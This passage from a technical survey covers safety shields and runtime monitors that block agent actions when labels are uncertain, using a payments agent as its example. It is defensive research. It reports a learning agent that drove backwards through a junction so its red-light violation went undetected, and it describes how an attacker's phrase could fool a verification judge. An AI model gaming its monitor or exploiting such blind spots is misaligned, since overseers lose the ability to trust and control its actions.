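The guarantee now depends on the error model instead of on perfect labels. In the payments example, small changes to the model make a large difference to the agent:

| Errors that the model permits | When the agent can pay |
|---|---|
| None | Whenever the last v or x was a v |
| Missed v and false x, at any time | Whenever the last reported v or x was a v |
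| Missed x, at any time | After a v, until the first step without a label |
| At most one false v in the whole run | After two reported v since the last x |
| False v, at any time | Never |
| Any error, at any time | Never |

A missed v or a false x can only cause false blocks, and allowing for these errors adds no others. But if the bank's notice of a payee change can go missing, an x might have occurred at any step without a label. The set of possible states then grows from {q1} to {q0, q1}, and the user has to pass verification again.

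To enforce a limit on errors, the shield has to record how many errors each possible history contains. If at most one v per run can be false, the shield starts with the pair (q0, 0), meaning "not verified, no errors so far". A reported v leads to two possible pairs, (q1, 0) if it is genuine and (q0, 1) if it is false. In the history that already contains an error, a second reported v must be genuine. Every possible pair then contains q1, so the agent can pay. This agrees with the earlier result that two reports are enough if at most one is false.

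If any label can be wrong at any time, the belief set is {q0, q1} after the first step and no report shrinks it. The shield therefore blocks every payment and allows only actions that the rule never forbids, such as balance enquiries. It does this whether errors occur once in ten steps or once in a million, because the belief set includes every possible state, however unlikely.

A designer can avoid this outcome by declaring certain errors impossible, but tests alone cannot justify that. If 10,000 test replies produced no false v, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. The designer needs to show that something in the system's design prevents the error, such as a status field that the identity service signs and ties to the login session.

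### Partially observable Markov decision processes

Researchers usually study this problem with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It extends the Markov decision process, with its states S, actions and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), in three ways:

- a probability distribution over starting states,
- a finite set of observations,
- a probability O(z | s) of observing z when the true state is s.

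The agent and the shield receive z but not s. For the payments agent, s would include whether the user is really verified, and z would be the labelling function's report.

In this literature, a "belief" is a probability distribution over the states, and its "support" is the set of states with a probability above zero. The support is the belief set. After an action a and an observation z, it becomes

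B′ = {s′ ∈ S : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s ∈ B, and O(z | s′) > 0}

The first condition moves every possible state forward, and the second removes the states that could not have produced z. Both depend only on whether a probability is zero. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) proves that if some strategy is certain to avoid the unsafe states and almost certain (probability 1) to reach a goal from one belief, then a strategy can do the same from every other belief with the same support. For avoidance, this is because a strategy has zero risk if no chain of possible steps leads to an unsafe state, whatever the exact probabilities of those steps.

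A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible belief sets. Chatterjee, Chmélik and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, note that deciding whether a strategy can reach a goal with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. They found that strategies with little memory are enough in many practical cases. Their method uses a SAT solver to search for these strategies without listing every belief set.

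### Belief-support shields in practice

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built shields of this kind for learning agents in six simulated grid worlds. In one, Obstacle, an agent crosses a grid with traps without knowing exactly where it starts or how far each move will take it. It observes only whether its current square is a trap, the exit or neither. The version they used has 37 states and therefore about 137 billion possible belief sets, but the software computed the shield in two seconds. The largest world has 5,976 states and took 167 seconds.

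A shield that only avoids traps could end up blocking every action. Carr and colleagues therefore required that the agent could also still reach its goal with probability 1. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes in each world and counted the episodes with a violation, averaged over the six worlds:

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
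| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Some agents also received the belief set as an extra input, without a shield. This helped them learn but did not prevent violations, because the set describes where the agent might be, not what its next action might cause.

The shield improved performance in some worlds and not in others. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. In Refuel, a rover must cross a grid without running out of fuel, and the shield sends it back to refuel whenever it might run out. When episodes were very short, an unshielded rover did better because it took the risk and often arrived in time.

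#### A model that is partly wrong

The guarantee depends on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities, so it holds even if a designer gets the probabilities wrong. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield for avoiding unsafe states remains valid if the model includes every transition that can really happen, even if it also includes some that cannot. The extra transitions only make the shield more cautious. If the shield must also keep the goal reachable, the model's transitions must match the real ones exactly, because the model's only route to the goal might use a transition that does not exist.

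A transition missing from the model can break the safety guarantee. If the model assumes that a robot slides at most two squares but the robot slides three, the belief set may no longer contain the true state. The shield then checks actions against a set of wrong states.

These theorems assume that the observation function O is correct, which is the main doubt when labels are uncertain. The same reasoning extends to O. If the model lists too many possible reports for a state, the belief set is larger than necessary, but the shield is still safe. If the model leaves out a report that can occur, the shield removes the true state when that report arrives. Sometimes this empties the belief set, which proves that the model is wrong, and the shield should then stop the agent. More often, other states remain and nothing reveals the mistake.

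#### Larger models

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide a model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a shield for each. Each part also includes the squares that the agent can reach in one step from inside it, so its shield covers moves across the border. The agent can take an action only if every part's shield allows it.

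| World | States in the full model | Single shield | Composed shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Among the models whose full size the paper lists, the size of the largest solvable one grew only about fivefold, from 10,368 to 49,235 states, although the paper describes the gain as two orders of magnitude. The number of states also doesn't reliably predict how hard a model is to solve. Obstacle timed out with 401 states, probably because its agent observes so little that very many belief sets are possible.

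The composed shields also prevented every violation, but agents using them reached the goal in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for agents using a single shield. After training, both groups reached it in 95% of runs. The researchers chose the divisions by hand.

A single automaton for the payments agent's ten open sessions has 1,024 ordinary states, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 possible belief sets. If the shield uses a separate automaton for each session instead, it only has to keep ten small sets, each of which is {q0}, {q1} or {q0, q1}.

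Sampling is another way to save computation, but it weakens the guarantee. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, combine a shield with a planner that represents the belief by a collection of sampled states. In their example, a robot on a slippery floor is in column 2 or 3 of a grid, and a move east takes it one or two squares. It could end up in column 3, 4 or 5, and column 5 contains an obstacle, so the shield forbids the move. They warn that the samples may miss an unsafe state, and the shield would then allow a dangerous action. If a state has a probability of 1%, 100 independent samples miss it 37% of the time.

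#### Noisy perception

In most of the worlds that Carr and colleagues built, observations are limited but rule out many states. A neural network that classifies camera images may confuse almost any state with several others. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* tests belief-support shields under such conditions, with mixed results:

| Task | Result with a belief-support shield |
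|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | About 97–99% of runs safe |
| Obstacle, with noisy observations | 98–99% of runs stuck, 1–2% crashed |
| TaxiNet (keeping an aircraft on the runway centreline) | No winning belief set, so almost all runs blocked at the start |
| Refuel, with fuel level and crashes hidden | Too many belief sets to compute a shield |

The shield works on CartPole because each observation nearly identifies the state. TaxiNet has only 16 states, but its perception errors, which come from real image data, leave so many of them possible that no action is safe in all of those. The shield treats a state with a probability of 49% the same as one with a probability of 0.01%.

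The crashes in Obstacle could be consistent with the safety proof, which assumes that the perception errors ruled out by the shield's error estimate never occur. The researchers computed this shield from a single estimate, and the simulation could produce errors that the estimate ruled out.

### Late observations

If observations arrive late, even an accurate report describes a past state. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) design shields for a known worst-case delay of d steps. The shield uses the last reported state and the d actions taken since then to work out every state the system could be in now, whatever the environment did in the meantime. It allows an action only if the action is safe in every one of those states.

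Such shields were tested in a driving simulator with half-second steps. A pedestrian can move one metre per step, so after a three-step delay they may be up to three metres from the reported position. The shield therefore brakes earlier as the delay grows. Often the pedestrian does not step towards the car, and the shield releases the brake. No violations occurred in the tests, although the shield occasionally had no safe action to offer because the model rounds positions and speeds.

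In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the delay. For the pedestrian scenario, it took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. The algorithm saves time by solving for short delays first. A state that is lost with a delay of one step is also lost with a delay of two, so the algorithm can discard it early.

In a second experiment, the agent was a robot that collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. Over 2,000 steps, a delay of three steps reduced the average number of treasures collected from 42.5 to 26.8 and raised the number of interventions from 91 to 122.

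These shields leave the agent some freedom because cars and pedestrians can move only so far during the delay. Payees have no similar limit, since a payee can change in a single step. If notices of payee changes may arrive five steps late, the first step without a label after a verification adds q0 to the belief set, and q0 stays there until the user passes verification again. The bank could solve this by letting each change of payee take effect only after five steps, so that the shield would receive the notice by then.

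### Monitors that answer "unknown"

Unlike a shield, a monitor can decline to give a verdict. Bollig defines three verdicts based on all runs that fit the observations so far: "true" if the rule holds in every run, "false" if it holds in none, and "?" otherwise. With perfect labels, "?" means only that the verdict depends on what happens next, but with uncertain labels it can also mean that what has already happened is unclear.

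A shield can sort proposed actions in the same way. In the belief set {q0, q1}, a balance enquiry is safe from both states, but a payment is safe from only one. The shield has to allow or refuse the payment now, so in practice it treats "unknown" as "no". Waiting may resolve the uncertainty, but there may be no limit on how long that takes. In one of Bollig's examples, every fault eventually causes a signal that reveals it to an observer, but the signal can take any number of steps to appear.

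How often a monitor has to answer "unknown" depends partly on how it stores what it does not know. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, give the example of a rule that the last three readings of a processor's load must add up to at most 15. The first reading is missing but lies between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. After the third reading, the total lies between 10 and 14. To update it, the monitor adds 7 and subtracts the missing first reading. If it stores only ranges, the new total lies between 12 and 20, so the verdict is "unknown". A symbolic monitor calls the missing reading u and calculates

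(u + 4 + 5) + 7 − u = 16

The unknown cancels out, and the monitor reports a definite violation.

The monitor's formulas could grow with every missing reading. Kallwies and colleagues prove that the monitor can compress them to a fixed size without losing any verdicts if the rule uses only yes-or-no values or only linear arithmetic. For rules that combine the two, no fixed size is always enough, so the monitor must use an approximation whose verdicts are correct but sometimes less definite.

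#### Assumptions that restore definite answers

Kallwies and colleagues tested their monitor on data from two emissions test drives. When they replaced a fifth of the readings with ranges of ±7% around the correct value, it still correctly determined whether each drive met the requirements. When readings were missing, it could not reach a verdict, because a missing value could be anything. Once they added the assumption that quantities such as speed and altitude change little from one reading to the next, the monitor reached the correct verdict with up to 4% of the readings missing.

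In a second test, the monitor had to find heartbeats in an electrocardiogram with gaps. The researchers assumed that beats are at least 160 readings apart, or about half a second. In one case, this assumption let the monitor identify a beat immediately after a gap, because it could rule out another beat in the gap.

Such assumptions have the same role as the error model, and a false one can produce a wrong answer that appears certain. For example, the assumption that heartbeats are at least half a second apart fails when the heart rate exceeds about 120 beats a minute, which is common during exercise. The payments shield could assume that nobody changes the payee within ten minutes of a verification. The belief set would then stay at {q1} for that time, even if notices can go missing. This assumption is sound if the bank enforces the delay, but if it only reflects how customers usually behave,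 a thief with access to the account can violate it.

### Actions that gather information

An agent can shrink its belief set by gathering information. In Evade, another world that Carr and colleagues tested, the agent has to reach an exit without meeting a faster robot. It sees only nearby squares, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one run, the robot could have been in so many places that the shield forbade two of the agent's moves. The agent then scanned the grid, which reduced the belief set.

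The payments agent can do the same by asking the identity service whether the user is currently verified. If the answer is always correct, it narrows {q0, q1} to either {q0} or {q1}. Calculating the winning region automatically accounts for such queries because it considers every observation that may follow an action. The agent can therefore still make progress from a belief set in which it cannot yet pay, if a useful query is available.

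The query must be safe in every possible state. Looking up a record usually is, but sending one cent to see whether the bank accepts it is a payment, so the shield must refuse it. The error model also needs a separate entry for the query. If at most one answer in the run can be wrong and the fact does not change in the meantime, two matching answers must be correct, so the agent needs at most three queries. If every answer could be wrong, no number of queries can give a worst-case guarantee.

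The same logic applies when the agent asks a person. If it asks the user "Have you passed verification?", an impostor will say yes. That answer is possible in both q0 and q1, so it leaves the belief set unchanged. A bank employee who checks the record independently can provide more information. The agent can also ask the user to pass verification again. A genuine v leads to q1 from either state, so nobody has to find out what the earlier ambiguous message meant.

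Each question takes time and attention, so a shield should ask only when the answer could change its decision, which happens when the proposed action is safe in some states in the belief set and unsafe in others. A designer should not assume that a person's approval is always correct, since the human reviewers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands. If the error model treats approval as infallible, each mistaken approval removes the true state from the belief set, and the shield allows the unsafe action.

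## Shields that weigh states by probability

A belief-set shield blocks every payment if the labelling function can output a false v at any time, however rarely. A shield can avoid this by keeping a probability for each state and allowing an action if its probability of being safe is at least β, a threshold the designer sets. The agent can then do more, but the shield no longer guarantees that the true trace obeys the rule. With β = 95%, up to one in 20 allowed payments may break it.

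The right threshold depends on how much damage each of the two errors does. Suppose that allowing a forbidden payment does 19 times as much damage as refusing a permitted one. Allowing a payment then does less expected damage than refusing it if the probability that it is permitted is more than 95%.

### Updating a probability

Suppose that 10% of sessions are verified. A detector, such as a language model that reads the conversation, reports "verified" in 95% of verified sessions and 5% of unverified ones. Out of 1,000 sessions, the 100 verified ones produce 95 reports and the 900 unverified ones produce 45. After a report, Bayes' rule gives

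P(verified | report) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 68%

which leaves a 32% chance that the user is not verified. The detector is right in 95% of sessions, but unverified sessions are so common that nearly a third of its "verified" reports are false. The result depends heavily on the share of verified sessions:

| Share of sessions that are verified | Chance that the user is not verified after one report |
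|---|---|
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.6% |

If a second detector with the same error rates also reports "verified", and its errors are independent of the first's, the 32% falls to 2.4%. A shield with β = 95% would therefore refuse a payment after one "verified" report and allow it after two. If the agent proposed a payment in each of the 1,000 sessions, this shield would allow about 90 of the 100 permitted payments and about 2 of the 900 forbidden ones, while a belief-set shield with the same detectors would allow no payments.

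The state can also change during a run. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the shield updates its probabilities b after an action a and a report z as follows:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / N

The sum over all states s uses the model to compute the probability of each next state s′ from the old probabilities. The factor O(z | s′) gives more weight to states that often produce the report z, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

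If the payee changes unnoticed in 2% of steps, for instance, the probability of "verified" shrinks by 2% at each step without a report. Starting from 97.6% after two reports, it is 95.6% after one step and 93.7% after two. The shield then refuses payments again until it receives new evidence. This works like letting verifications expire, except that the rate of payee changes determines the time limit.

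### Asking the same judge again

Asking the same judge twice is much less useful than asking two independent judges. A language model that always picks its most probable next token will give the same answer to the same text, so the second answer adds no new information. Random sampling makes the answers vary, but the model is still reading the same ambiguous sentence and is prone to the same errors.

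Suppose the second answer repeats the first in 90% of cases and is an independent draw in the other 10%. After a first "verified", the judge says "verified" again in 99.5% of verified sessions and 90.5% of unverified ones. Since a second "verified" is nearly as likely in either case, it lowers the chance that the user is unverified only from 32% to 30%. A shield that treated the answers as independent would calculate 2.4% and allow the payment.

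New evidence, such as the identity service's record, helps more than a new opinion on old evidence.

### A classifier that outputs a set of states

The update needs the probability of each report in each state. For a camera, this would mean modelling how every position of a robot turns into an image. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* avoids this by having the image classifier output a set of states instead of its single best guess. The method has three steps:

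1. Calculate a shield for an agent that always perceives its true state. For each state and action, find the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, assuming the agent takes this action first and then acts as safely as possible. Allow the action if this probability is at most r.
2. Use conformal calibration on labelled images to make the classifier output sets that contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
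3. While the agent runs, allow an action only if the shield from step 1 allows it in every state in the current set.

The last step resembles a belief-set shield, but the set comes from the current image alone and may leave out the true state. The 95% is an average over pairs of images and true states like those in the calibration data, and over possible calibration samples, so it does not hold for each state separately. If one position accounts for 5% of the images and the classifier's set misses it every time, the average can still be 95%.

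The 5% miss rate is for a single image. If misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 images would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A miss does not always lead to a dangerous action, because the action may still be safe in the true state.

The paper proves a safety theorem only for agents that perceive their state perfectly. If the agent starts in a safe state and the shield always leaves it an action, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is at most

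1 − (1 − r)^H

With r = 10% and H = 30, this limit is 96%, so it guarantees very little. For imperfect perception, the researchers would like to guarantee that, with the chosen probability, each allowed action leaves the agent able to keep its future risk below r if it perceives perfectly from then on. They leave the proof to future work.

The method was tested on a simulated wheeled robot that follows the centre line of a taxiway, as a stand-in for an aircraft. Its classifier sorts camera images into 15 states, which combine five distances from the line with three headings. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced the number of runs that ended off the taxiway or pointing too far to one side. But it also made the sets of possible states larger, so the robot more often got stuck because no action was safe in every state in the set. Compared with a shield that used only the classifier's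 best guess, the robot sometimes completed more runs at 95% coverage but completed fewer at the higher levels.

### Error rates known only within ranges

Interval POMDP shielding does use a model of the detector's errors, but it allows for the fact that designers estimate error rates from limited data. Suppose that a designer tests the verification detector on 100 verified and 100 unverified sessions, and it makes five mistakes in each group. At 95% confidence, the true detection rate lies between 88.7% and 98.4%, and the rate of false reports between 1.6% and 11.3%. If 10% of sessions are verified, the chance that a user is unverified after one report then lies between

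(0.90 × 0.016) / (0.90 × 0.016 + 0.10 × 0.984) ≈ 13%

and

(0.90 × 0.113) / (0.90 × 0.113 + 0.10 × 0.887) ≈ 53%

A cautious shield has to use the top of the range, 53%. With 10,000 test sessions of each kind and the same share of mistakes, the range narrows to 30% to 34%.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* extends this calculation to a whole run. Like the conformal method, it starts from a shield for perfect perception. It then tracks every probability distribution over the states that is consistent with the history and with some choice of error rates within the ranges. The exact set quickly becomes too complicated to store, so the software keeps only an upper and a lower limit on each state's probability. It calculates these limits by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a quantity under linear constraints. The limits may include impossible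 distributions, but they never exclude a possible one. The shield allows an action only if the action is acceptable with a probability of at least β under every distribution within the limits.

The resulting guarantee contains two probabilities. Let λ be the designer's confidence that all the ranges contain the true error rates. Let γ be the lowest probability with which an acceptable action keeps a safe system safe for one more step. If the system starts in a safe state and the model of its movements is correct, then

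with probability at least λ over the test data, P(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H

If the designer collected the test data many times, the ranges would be right in at least a fraction λ of cases. The other probability is an average over runs, including the system's random movements and the detector's random errors. For a single decision, β is an average over all the situations that could have produced the same history. A customer whose sessions are unusually hard to label can therefore face a much higher risk than 1 − β.

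The guaranteed chance of staying safe also falls quickly as runs get longer. With β = 95% and γ = 1, it is only 36% over 20 steps. Raising it to 95% would require a β of about 99.7%.

#### Results in simulation

In the TaxiNet task, where a belief-set shield blocked almost every run at the start, shields that use probabilities let about half of the runs finish safely. The table shows the results at the threshold that gave each shield the fewest failures, over 200 runs of 20 steps in TaxiNet and 25 in Obstacle:

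| Shield | TaxiNet: failed / stuck / safe | Obstacle: failed / stuck / safe |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution, from estimated error rates | 35.5% / 15.5% / 49% | 16% / 52% / 32% |
| A sample of possible distributions | 26.5% / 26.5% / 47% | 8% / 86% / 6% |
| Limits that cover every possible distribution | 25.5% / 21.5% / 53% | 6% / 80% / 14% |

Allowing for uncertain error rates reduced failures in both tasks, but it left many more runs stuck in Obstacle, and a quarter of TaxiNet runs still failed. Only the shield in the last row has the guarantee, and its calculations were too slow for the two larger tasks, CartPole and Refuel.

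A separate experiment compared these shields with the conformal one, using the taxiing robot's perception data. With the conformal shield at its safest setting, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. With the shield that has limits on every distribution, 32% failed and 46% got stuck. At the settings that gave the most safe runs, the conformal shield completed 25% and the shield with a single distribution completed 38%. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the fact that the conformal shield does not use earlier images. None of these results would be acceptable for a real aircraft, which suggests that this classifier was too inaccurate for any shield to compensate.

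### When deployment differs from calibration

A shield changes which states an agent visits, and this alone can invalidate a conformal guarantee. Suppose the classifier's sets contain the true state 99% of the time near the centre line and 60% of the time near the edge of the taxiway. If 10% of the calibration images come from near the edge, average coverage is about 95%. If the agent later spends half its time near the edge, average coverage drops to about 80%.

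The conformal method would first use calibration data from an unshielded agent that acts at random, but the shielded agent will visit a different mix of states. The method's developers acknowledge this problem and suggest running the shielded agent, recalibrating on its data and repeating the process. They haven't tested whether this restores the guarantee.

Interval POMDP shielding is not affected by such a change, because it estimates a separate error rate for each state, and the classifier misreads the edge at the same rate no matter how often the robot is near it. But the ranges for these error rates only allow for chance in a limited sample. The method fails if a change in conditions moves the error rates outside their ranges, for example if the test images came from sunny days and the robot now drives in fog.

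For a language-model agent, the conditions change when the identity service rewords its messages or the company updates the judge. An attacker can also change them on purpose. Suppose fraudsters find a phrase that raises the rate of false "verified" reports from 5% to 50%. After a "verified" report, the true chance that the user is unverified is 83%, but the shield still calculates 32%. If fraudsters also start more sessions, the share of verified sessions falls below 10% and the true chance rises further.

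### Estimating labels or the automaton's state

A designer also has to choose what to estimate. The shield can estimate each proposition separately and let the automaton combine them, or it can estimate the automaton's state directly from the whole history. The best comparisons come from research on reward machines. A reward machine is an automaton whose transitions give out rewards, so that a learning agent earns more when it does things in the right order. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, and again Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compared three methods for agents that receive unreliable labels:

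- **Thresholding** treats a proposition as true if its probability is at least 50%, and runs the automaton on the result.
- **Independent updating** keeps the probability of each proposition and uses it to update a probability for each automaton state, as if the errors at different steps were independent.
- **Direct estimation** trains a recurrent neural network, which reads the history step by step and keeps a memory of it, to output the probability of each automaton state.

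In one of their simulated tasks, a car has to fetch a package without running a red light. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the junction. Because the light is green more often than red, thresholding always gives the label "did not run a red light" in that case. The learning agent learned to drive through the junction backwards. For a shield, the proposition "ran a red light" can only count against safety, and the agent found a way to keep the labelling function from detecting it.

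Independent updating fails in a different way. A cleaning robot must make sure three kitchen chores are done, and each has a one-in-three chance of being done already. The robot learns nothing while it stays outside the kitchen, so the probability for each chore should stay at one third. Independent updating instead treats each step as a new chance that the chore is done, so after t steps it gives a probability of 1 − (2/3)^t, which is 98% after ten steps. The trained robot often stayed outside and never cleaned anything.

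It is a mistake to count repeated readings from the same sensor as independent evidence. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a robot looking for a coffee machine. The sensor is 99% accurate, but only 2 of the 108 squares have a coffee machine, so one detection leaves the robot 65% sure. If the robot stays on the same square and gets the same reading twice more, treating the readings as independent raises this to 96%.

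#### What the comparisons found

In the 2024 experiments, agents using direct estimation earned about as much reward as an agent with perfect labels in all four simulated tasks. Direct estimation also gave the most accurate probabilities for the automaton's state. Thresholding and independent updating worked well in some tasks and badly in others. Agents with a memory but no automaton made little progress in any task.

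Li and colleagues also prove that direct estimation has a theoretical advantage when the agent cannot observe everything. Even with the best possible estimate of each proposition, the other two methods can end up with the wrong probabilities because they cannot revise an earlier label. In the earlier example, the user passes verification and later mentions that their son typed in the code. A network that reads the whole history can learn to lower the probability of q1 then, but an automaton that has already processed v needs an extra label or a corrected log.

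Direct estimation is harder to build. Its network must be trained on histories labelled with the correct automaton state at each step, and each new rule requires a new network. Li and colleagues used 2,000 training episodes for each of the three larger tasks. They warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn, and these may be the ones that matter most for a safety rule. Separate labels can instead come from a general model. In the traffic-light task, GPT-4o labelled images nearly as well as a classifier trained for that purpose.

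An automaton is the better choice when labels are reliable or their errors are unrelated to one another, but it does worse when the same error repeats over many steps. Alamdari and colleagues found that a formal monitor tracked the order of events better than language models did. This seems to conflict with that limitation, but most of the monitor's labels were correct, and the language models had no training on the particular rule.

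A designer can also keep the automaton and correct for repeated evidence. In a task where a robot digs for gold, Li and colleagues updated the probability only the first time the robot dug in each square, because digging there again cannot change whether the square holds gold or iron pyrite. This made the method much more robust to labelling errors. The payments shield could do the same by updating only when a new message or record arrives, not when the judge rereads an old one. This works when the designer knows which labels share a source.

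Parac and colleagues use independent updating and learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. They acknowledge that repeated readings inflate the probabilities, but report little practical effect in their tasks. They also show that thresholding can be fragile. With sensors that left the agent 80% sure after a detection, a 70% threshold worked well, but a 90% threshold rejected every detection, so the agent learned nothing.

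All three papers measure reward, not safety. The car that runs a red light loses some reward but can gain more by delivering the package, so a high average reward doesn't show that violations are rare. None of the comparisons reports how often a shield misses violations or blocks safe actions. Their results on how errors build up in an automaton are useful for designing a shield, but don't establish which design is safest.

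### Probabilistic labels and symbolic rules

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, apply probabilistic labels to the answers of a language model. Their system checks each answer against a written policy before the user receives it. A language model first turns the policy into predicates, such as "the request is harmful" and "the response is harmful", and into rules that combine them. This happens once. For each new answer, a judge model then considers every predicate in turn, and the system compares the probabilities that the judge assigns to the words "True" and "False":

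p = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules with uncertain facts, calculates the probability that each rule applies. If a rule requires both a harmful request and a harmful response, and the judge gives them probabilities of 80% and 70%, ProbLog multiplies these to get 56%. This is above the system's threshold of 50%, so the model has to refuse or rewrite its answer.

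Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two predicates are independent. If they are related, the true probability could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The judge's probabilities may also be wrong, because a language model that assigns 80% to "True" is not necessarily right 80% of the time.

The system acts on the probability of the most likely rule, not the probability that at least one rule applies. Otherwise, a detailed policy would trigger too easily. Twenty independent rules, each with a 5% chance of applying, would give a 64% chance that at least one applies, even though there is little evidence for any of them.

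Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on XSTest, a set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that may look harmful. All the methods used the same model, Phi-3 14B, and a different model graded the answers:

| Method | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
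| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers and caused 23 more needless refusals. These figures compare only one point on each method's trade-off curve, so they don't show that the rules improved the trade-off. A stricter judge might have done equally well. A clearer advantage of PL-Guard is that a reviewer can inspect each predicate's probability to find which predicate caused a refusal.

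Making the policy more detailed, by going from 4 predicates to 16, reduced harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.5% and needless refusals from 16.4% to 14.4%. Using 24 predicates made no further difference. Each check in this test covered one prompt and one answer, so the system needed no record of earlier events. To enforce the payments rule, it would need an automaton and a way to handle errors that repeat over many steps.

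### Learning danger from outcomes

A guardrail can also work without named propositions. Its designer collects runs, marks which ones ended badly, and trains a model to predict a bad outcome from the history so far. Huang and colleagues' PrefixGuard, which sorts steps into event types with no fixed meaning, works this way. The designer doesn't have to define "verified" or "personal data", and the model may pick up warning signs that no rule covers.

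This moves the labelling problem to the end of the run, when people or a benchmark must decide which outcomes were bad. A harmful action that doesn't affect the final result can go unnoticed, as in the retail runs that succeeded despite breaking a rule.

A learned guardrail also needs examples of the danger. The payments automaton blocks an unverified payment even if no agent has ever attempted one, because the rule covers it. A model trained on outcomes may not flag a kind of harm that is missing from its data. Conformal calibration of its score does not solve this, because calibration also relies on past violations. The reward-machine experiments suggest that learning from outcomes alone takes more data. In the office tasks of Parac and colleagues, an agent with a memory but no reward machine never solved a task reliably, even with perfect labels. But that agent was learning how to act,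 which may be harder than learning to recognise danger.

### Tests on language-model agents

None of the shields in this section that come with a probabilistic safety guarantee has results on language-model agents:

| Method | Tested on |
|---|---|
| Conformal safety shielding | A simulated taxiing robot |
| Interval POMDP shielding | Four simulated control and navigation tasks |
| Reward machines with noisy labels | Grid worlds and other simulated tasks |
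| PL-Guard | A language model answering single prompts, without tools |
| PrefixGuard | Recorded runs of language-model agents |

For the payments agent, the calculations would be easy because the automaton has only two ordinary states, but finding trustworthy error rates would be much harder. If 10% of sessions are verified and the detection rate is exactly 95%, a shield with β = 95% can allow a payment after one report only if the rate of false reports is at most 0.56%. To establish this at 95% confidence, the designer would need about 540 unverified test sessions with no false reports. Those sessions would have to resemble the ones in which customers, or people posing as them, later ask the agent to pay. An attacker who finds one wording that the judge misreads can reuse it in every session.
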